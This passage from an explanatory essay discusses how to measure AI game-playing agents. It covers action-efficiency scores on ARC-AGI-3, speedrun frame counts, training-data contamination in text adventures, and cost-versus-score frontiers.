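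The cap keeps one level from dominating the total. If a person needs 20 actions and an agent finds a bug that ends the level in two, the agent's uncapped squared score of 100 would outweigh its scores on all the other levels. But once the strongest agents reach the cap on most levels, the total can no longer show which of them learns from the fewest actions.

By November 2026, several models were near the top. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Argon, these match the adapter scores that Faisal reports, so the score for Fable 5.2 presumably also comes from the adapter. Faisal gives the Standard scores too:

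| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported a score of 79% for Fable 5.2 in the Standard harness in November. With either figure, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra in one harness and trails it in the other. The adapter scores show which model works best in its provider's own software, while the Standard scores show which performs best when it has to manage its own notes. The adapter scores are too close to the maximum to reveal much about action efficiency.

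### Earlier attempts that the score leaves out

The score is meant for agents that are playing each game for the first time. The foundation demonstrated the effect of prior knowledge by publishing a program that replays human moves and scores 100% on all 25 public games. The program needs few actions because the human players had already explored the games. The official leaderboard therefore excludes scores on the public games.

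Repeated runs also raise the score, though less obviously. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 98.98% for a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In Schema, the model writes each game's rules as a program and uses the program to plan. They first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game, then used Claude Fable 5 to rerun the games that scored below 80, keeping the higher score for each.

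The reported score leaves out the actions of the discarded run. If a level has a baseline of 100 actions, and the first run fails after 400 actions while the second completes the level in 100, the reported level score is 100%. Counting all 500 actions would give (100 / 500)² = 4%. This is the same problem as reporting the best of several attempts, and including actions in the score solves it only if the count covers every attempt. Zeng and colleagues state their rule, so readers can at least take it into account.

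### Frames to a Pokémon badge

Speedrunning, the hobby of finishing a video game as fast as possible, offers a simpler score: the time to a fixed goal. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, in *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, measure the number of emulator frames that agents need to reach a goal in ten games. In Pokémon Blue, the goal is the first gym badge:

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Multiple of the record |
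|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8 |
| Kimi K3 | badge not reached | – |

If only completion were scored, the first three models would tie. The frame count distinguishes them without squaring, weights or a cap. The ARC-AGI-3 formula, with the record as baseline, would give them 6.4%, 2.0% and 0.7%, which makes it harder to see that the slowest took only three times as long as the fastest.

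The result is a steps-to-target measure that counts frames instead of steps. It has the same difficulty with failures, since Kimi K3 never reached the badge and so has no frame count. Fujinuma and colleagues therefore also plot the frame count at which each model passes each of thirteen milestones on the way to the badge, which shows that Kimi K3 stalled at the eighth.

However, the number of frames is different from the number of decisions. Frames pass during animations and while a character walks, so an agent that makes fewer but slower moves may lose to one that makes many quick ones. The human record is also a much harder standard than the ARC-AGI-3 baseline because it comes from a player who knew the game thoroughly, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 testers had never seen their games before.

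Fujinuma and colleagues also test agents that never see the screen. Such an agent edits a complete list of inputs, and the software replays the list and reports the frame at which it reached the goal. The agent repeats this for 200 turns, and its score is the fastest replay. On the first level of the platform game SuperTux, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the goal in 1,844 frames when it wrote its own list. When it started from a slow list of 9,498 frames, it only got down to 9,428.

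That second score leaves out most of the frames played to achieve it. Two hundred replays of about 9,500 frames each total 1.9 million, around 200 times the reported figure. The minimum time falls with more attempts for the same reason that a maximum score rises. When the researchers allowed up to 200 replays per turn instead of one, GLM 5.2 came close to the human record on a level of Super Mario Land. They conclude that the number of replays affects the result more than the choice of model. A speedrunning table for agents should therefore list the number of attempts.

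The PokéAgent Challenge, a contest at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, also has a speedrunning track. According to Fujinuma and colleagues, the track covers only Pokémon, and its agents choose their moves from the screen while they play. Its results are closer to the live Pokémon runs above than to the edited ones, because the agent can't go back and improve a finished run.

### Three agents with the same score

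A combined score is most useful for agents under one set of rules that complete most levels with a few times the human count or less. Elsewhere, very different kinds of play can lead to the same number. These three invented agents all score 25% on a set of five-level games:

| Levels completed | Actions on completed levels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| all levels of every game | 2 times the baseline | 25% |
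| levels 1 to 3 of every game | 1.26 times the baseline | 25% |
| all levels of a quarter of the games, none elsewhere | equal to the baseline | 25% |

The agent in the top row wastes too many moves, while the one in the middle row gets stuck on harder levels. The agent in the bottom row plays as well as the baseline in games it works out how to play, but it doesn't work out most of the games. A developer would work on a different problem for each agent, and a user who only needs the games finished would choose the agent in the top row.

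Two more columns are enough to tell these agents apart: the share of levels completed and the median ratio of agent to human actions on those levels. The ratio should have no cap, so that it still distinguishes between agents that beat the human baseline. Readers should compare it only on levels that both agents completed. Otherwise, an agent that completes only easy levels may look more efficient than one that also completes hard ones.

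The foundation already plots the level human players reach against the total number of actions they have taken. The same chart for an agent is a score–budget curve. It shows how far the agent had come after 100 or 1,000 actions and where it stopped, and readers cannot work out either from the final percentage.

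## What a step count leaves out: prior knowledge, computation and money

Two agents can each take 1,000 environment steps and still use very different resources. One may use a language model trained on walkthroughs of the game, while the other starts with an untrained network. One run may cost $5 and the other a few cents. A step count leaves out these differences because they arise before the run or between steps.

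### What GLoW's contamination test can rule out

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if a model's training data contained the answers. For a text adventure, the answers are walkthroughs, and players have published many for Zork1. Kim and Hwang tested GPT-4.1 mini, the model in all five of their language-model agents, for such knowledge:

1. They followed each game's walkthrough for up to 300 steps.
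2. They drew a map of the places it visited and the moves between them.
3. They asked the model how to get from one of these places to another, without showing it any of the game.
4. They counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact sequence of moves.

Accuracy ranged from 1.4% on Pentari (1 of 70 questions) to 19.7% on Ludicorp (63 of 320), and was 10.9% on Zork1. Kim and Hwang write that accuracy was below 10% on 8 of the 11 games, but their table shows only 6. They conclude that the agents' scores come from exploration and reasoning, not memorised solutions.

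The test makes it unlikely that GPT-4.1 mini can recite most routes through these games. It can't rule out partial knowledge, because a route counts only if every move is right. A model that gets each move right 80% of the time would know most of the map but give a whole ten-move route correctly only 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7% of the time, which is almost exactly the Zork1 result. But guessing can inflate scores on short routes, since a model that guesses among four directions gets a one-move route right a quarter of the time. Kim and Hwang attribute their higher figures to such lucky matches. They could check this by asking the same questions about made-up games with similar maps.

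The questions also cover only directions, so they can't detect other useful knowledge. Knowledge that darkness is deadly in Zork1, for example, may save an agent more steps than knowledge of the way to the cellar. Cui and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet referred to a "grue", the monster that eats players in the dark, in its written reasoning before the word had appeared in the game. Kim and Hwang's later claim that GLoW surpasses XTX is based on the larger GPT-4.1, and the results for GPT-4.1 mini don't show what prior knowledge that model has.

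Contamination is a smaller problem in comparisons among the five language-model agents. ReAct uses the same model as GLoW and therefore has the same knowledge of Ludicorp, but its maximum score there is 19.7, against 73.7 for GLoW. GLoW may make better use of that knowledge, but the knowledge alone can't explain the gap. But in comparisons with XTX or DRRN, knowledge of the games could explain part of the reduction in steps.

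### Newer models and a less familiar game

The evidence of contamination is much stronger for newer models. On the first step of Zork1, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary contained the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues conclude that part of a frontier model's Jericho score comes from carrying out a remembered plan. They think Astra differs from earlier models less in what it remembers than in its ability to return to the plan after a death or an unexpected event.

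Even so, an agent can evidently know a lot about a game and still play it badly. Astra averaged only 39.5% of the points on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a famous and well-documented game, after 500 steps. On Ludicorp it averaged 21.6%, while GLoW reached a maximum of 49% with a much weaker model, although GLoW had twice as many steps and a list of valid actions.

Cui and colleagues also had Astra play Break-In, a less documented game outside their benchmark, with the built-in hints switched off. In one puzzle, a cockerel guards a chicken coop. Astra's reasoning connected a red hat with the cockerel's red comb at step 177. Astra put the hat on at step 217, and the cockerel let it into the coop at step 231. Astra seems to have solved the puzzle by inference, but one puzzle in one run doesn't show how much of the Jericho score depends on memory. Cui and colleagues recommend newly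 written games, because an obscure game stops being a fair test once its transcripts enter the next model's training data.

### People also bring knowledge to a game

Comparisons between people and reinforcement-learning agents raise the same issue. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) point out that DQN played each Atari game for about 924 hours, while the professional player it was compared with had about two hours of practice. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recorded people's progress on several games and found that they needed only minutes to learn to play well.

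Those minutes don't include everything the players learned earlier in life. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes, monsters and a key, then made versions without the familiar cues. One version replaced the recognisable objects with plain blocks, and another used a patterned background to hide which surfaces a player could stand on. People finished the original in under two minutes, but they needed more than 20 and explored almost at random when the researchers hid the main object cues together.

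The researchers tested a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game. Removing the meaning of the objects hardly affected the agent, because it had never used that meaning. It learned more slowly when objects with the same function no longer looked alike. The experiment therefore separates a player's prior knowledge from patterns that any learner can find in the game.

Researchers could do the same with text adventures, for example by rearranging the map of Zork1, renaming its places and changing its puzzles while keeping the difficulty about the same. Suppose a language-model agent scores 70 points in the original and 45 in the altered version, while a reinforcement-learning agent scores 100 in both. About 25 of the first agent's points would depend on knowing Zork1 itself. General knowledge, such as what a lantern is for, would still help it earn the other 45. Whether that is an unfair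 advantage depends on the purpose of the comparison, since an agent working in a new building can use general knowledge there too.

### What a step costs

Kim and Hwang's runs cost $4 to $6 each, or about half a cent per step. They paid $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens, so $5 would buy at most 12.5 million tokens, or 12,500 per step. At the same cost per step, XTX's budget of 800,000 steps would cost $3,200 to $4,800. This assumes that episodes stay at 50 steps, because steps cost more in longer episodes.

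The choice of model changes the price of a run but not its step count. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost five times as much per token as GPT-4.1 mini. If GLoW used the same number of tokens with the larger model, a run would cost $20 to $30, and the table would still list 1,000 steps.

For a reinforcement-learning agent, the main cost is time on hardware. The number of steps doesn't determine that cost, because it also depends on how fast the agent plays and learns. With an assumed price of $2 per hour for one graphics processor (GPU), 800,000 steps would cost:

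| Length of the run | Steps per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 89 | $5 |
| 1 day | 9.3 | $48 |
| 1 week | 1.3 | $336 |
| 10 weeks | 0.13 | $3,360 |

At this price, one GLoW run is cheaper than one XTX run unless the XTX run finishes within two or three hours. But GLoW costs more per step unless an XTX run takes more than two months. If a paper reports its hardware type and hours, readers can fill in the right row.

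Help from the benchmark, such as a list of valid actions, can also make training take longer. Cui and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks. Training took 22 hours on average on a cluster of H100 GPUs, but 54 hours when the prompt included the list of valid actions. The number of valid commands in ScienceWorld can grow very quickly, and the benchmark has to generate them all.

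Once a network is trained, it can play more games at almost no extra cost, while a language-model agent needs new calls for each game. Suppose training a network costs $300 and a ReAct episode costs 25 cents, a twentieth of a $5 run. The two cost the same at 1,200 episodes, and the network is cheaper after that. GLoW doesn't have this disadvantage if the user needs only one replayable route.

### Drawing a cost–score frontier

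Leaving out cost can lead researchers to credit the wrong method. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) retested three elaborate programming agents on HumanEval, the problems Chen and colleagues used for Codex, and compared them with simple strategies. One of these strategies, called warming, asks the model again, up to five times, if its program fails the example tests, and makes the replies slightly more random each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times as much. Planning or reflection may therefore have contributed less to the agents' scores than repeated attempts.

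The researchers recommend plotting cost against accuracy and looking for the frontier, which consists of the agents that offer the best score for their price. For game-playing agents, this takes four steps:

1. Run each agent several times and calculate its mean cost and mean score, including the cost of failed runs.
2. Plot cost on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical one.
3. Remove every agent for which another one costs no more and scores at least as well, with an advantage in at least one of the two.
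4. Connect the remaining agents with straight lines and remove any that lie below a line between two others.

Five invented agents show how this works:

| Agent | Cost per run | Mean score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 20 | yes |
| B | $4 | 35 | no, below the line from A to C |
| C | $5 | 60 | yes |
| D | $10 | 55 | no, C is cheaper and better |
| E | $20 | 70 | yes |

No single agent beats B on both cost and score. But a user who picks A for a quarter of the runs and C for the rest pays an average of $4 per run and gets a mean score of 50, which is 15 points more than B's. This works only over many runs, because someone who can afford only one gets either A's 20 points or C's 60. On a plot of score against cost, mixtures of A and C lie on a straight line only if the cost axis is linear.

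The frontier can look more precise than it is. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks for about $40,000 and plotted accuracy against both dollars and tokens. Srinivasan (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, reanalysed the leaderboard's data on seven benchmarks. In 27 of 35 comparisons between neighbouring agents on the frontier, the difference in accuracy was too small to resolve statistically. The reported costs also differed from estimates based on token counts by a factor of up to 11.7. Researchers should therefore publish error margins for the scores and the token counts behind the costs.

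More repetitions would help, but they are expensive. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), testing one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800. Srinivasan found that a researcher who only wants to choose an agent can spend far less with successive halving, which tests every candidate on a few tasks, drops the weaker ones and spends the remaining budget on the rest. On a benchmark of programming tasks, this method reached the selection target for 6.6% of the cost of testing every candidate on every task, assuming the cost of each task was known beforehand.

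A score–budget curve can also show costs if its horizontal axis is converted from steps to dollars. In the invented example from the equal-budget comparison, the language-model agent needs 1,000 steps to reach 40 points, which cost $5 at half a cent per step. The reinforcement-learning agent needs 200,000 steps, which cost $2.22 at $2 per GPU-hour if it takes 50 steps per second, and $11.11 if it takes 10. To reach 45 points, the language-model agent needs 10,000 steps, which cost $50, and the reinforcement-learning agent needs 300,000, which cost $3.33 or $16.67 depending on its speed. The language-model agent is therefore more expensive for the higher target in both cases, despite needing far fewer steps.

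### Which resources to count

Researchers disagree about what belongs in the total, partly because they want to answer different questions:

| What to count | Question | Comparison of GLoW and XTX |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the test game | How much play does an agent need in this game? | 1,000 to 1,680 against 800,000 steps |
| Test steps and pretraining | Which method learns more from all its data? | GLoW's model has probably read far more text |
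| Total cost | What is the cheapest way to reach a given score? | $4 to $6 against the price of XTX's hardware time |

Counting only steps in the test game makes the most sense when actions are slow, expensive or dangerous. *World Models As An Intermediary Between Agents And The Real World* (Yang, 2026) gives the examples of operating robots, machine-learning engineering and scientific experiments. If each action took a minute, 1,000 steps would take less than 17 hours and 800,000 would take a year and a half. A few dollars for a language model would hardly matter, and neither would the cost of pretraining, since the model already exists. Text adventures run quickly, so Jericho's games are only a stand-in for such tasks. They are a good stand-in only if the model hasn't already read the solution, because a new experiment would have no published walkthrough.

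Anyone comparing how much methods learn from data has good reason to count pretraining as well. If each of XTX's 800,000 steps returned 100 tokens of text, the agent would have received 80 million tokens. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens is trained on 125,000 times as much text. Counting only game steps would credit GLoW's method with knowledge that came from its language model's pretraining.

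It is hard to decide how much of the pretraining cost to assign to one run. If pretraining cost $100 million and the model served a billion runs, each run's share would be 10 cents. If the model had been trained only for this experiment, the experiment's share would be the full $100 million. The price per token may already include part of the pretraining cost, in which case adding a share would count that part twice. An experiment can avoid the problem by giving both methods the same pretrained model, for example by starting the reinforcement-learning agent from the model that GLoW uses. Any remaining difference would then come from the methods rather than the pretraining.

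Total cost is the most useful measure for someone who has to choose an agent and pay for it. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) distinguish this purpose from the scientific comparison of models. Prices are a poor scientific measure because they fall over time and large providers can charge less, but a buyer needs to know them. Substitutes such as the number of parameters can mislead. In June 2024, one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although the two looked about equally expensive on a chart based on active parameters. A report that lists tokens, hardware hours and the date of the prices lets later readers recalculate the cost.

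### Small networks that explore for a language model

Hybrid agents make the choice of resource especially important. In SCOUT, small neural networks explore a game and a language model learns from what they found. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, tested it on six kinds of puzzles and games, including Sudoku, the box-pushing game Sokoban and a 2×2 Rubik's Cube. Training has three stages:

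1. Exploration. A network with about 10,000 parameters learns the game by reinforcement learning on an ordinary processor.
2. Distillation. The trained network plays 4,000 episodes. The program turns them into text, and the language model learns to imitate the moves.
3. Evolving. The language model plays the game itself and improves by reinforcement learning.

SCOUT raised the average score of a language model with 3 billion parameters from 0.18 to 0.86, where 1 is the maximum. Direct training, which is reinforcement learning without the small networks, raised it to only 0.38. On the Cube scrambled with three turns, 200 rounds of training took 9.6 GPU-hours with SCOUT and 24.0 with direct training, a reported saving of 60%. The small network's exploration added ten minutes on an ordinary processor. After those 200 rounds, SCOUT solved 90% of the cubes and direct training 14%. The saving at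 an equal score would therefore be larger than 60%, if direct training ever reached 90%.

The saving is in GPU time and doesn't show that SCOUT needs fewer environment steps. A fair step count has to include the small network's training, its 4,000 recorded episodes and the language model's own play. If the recorded episodes had the same 25-move limit that the language model has on most of the tasks, the recordings alone could take 100,000 steps. A fast simulator would run those steps in almost no time, but on a robot that needs a minute per move, they would take 69 days and become the slowest part of the method.

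The comparison should also include the small networks on their own. The better of the two types that Wang and colleagues trained averaged 0.83, close to SCOUT's 0.86. On the Cube with three turns, it solved 91%, one point more than SCOUT, without using a GPU, so it is the better and cheaper choice for someone who only wants that puzzle solved.

The language model adds more elsewhere. On Sudoku it scored 0.97, compared with 0.85 for the best small network. When the researchers stopped training a small network early, at a Sudoku score of 0.55, the language model that learned from it still reached 0.98. A single language model trained on five of the tasks in turn averaged 0.91 on them, whereas the researchers trained the small networks separately for each task.

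Wang and colleagues call their tasks "unseen" because a language model predicts the text descriptions of the game positions poorly. The notation is therefore unfamiliar, but the model's training data may still have included the rules of Sudoku and advice on how to solve it. Two of the larger models they tested, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-nano, solved every Sudoku without training on the task. Their step count would correctly be zero, but that figure would leave out everything they had already learned about Sudoku.
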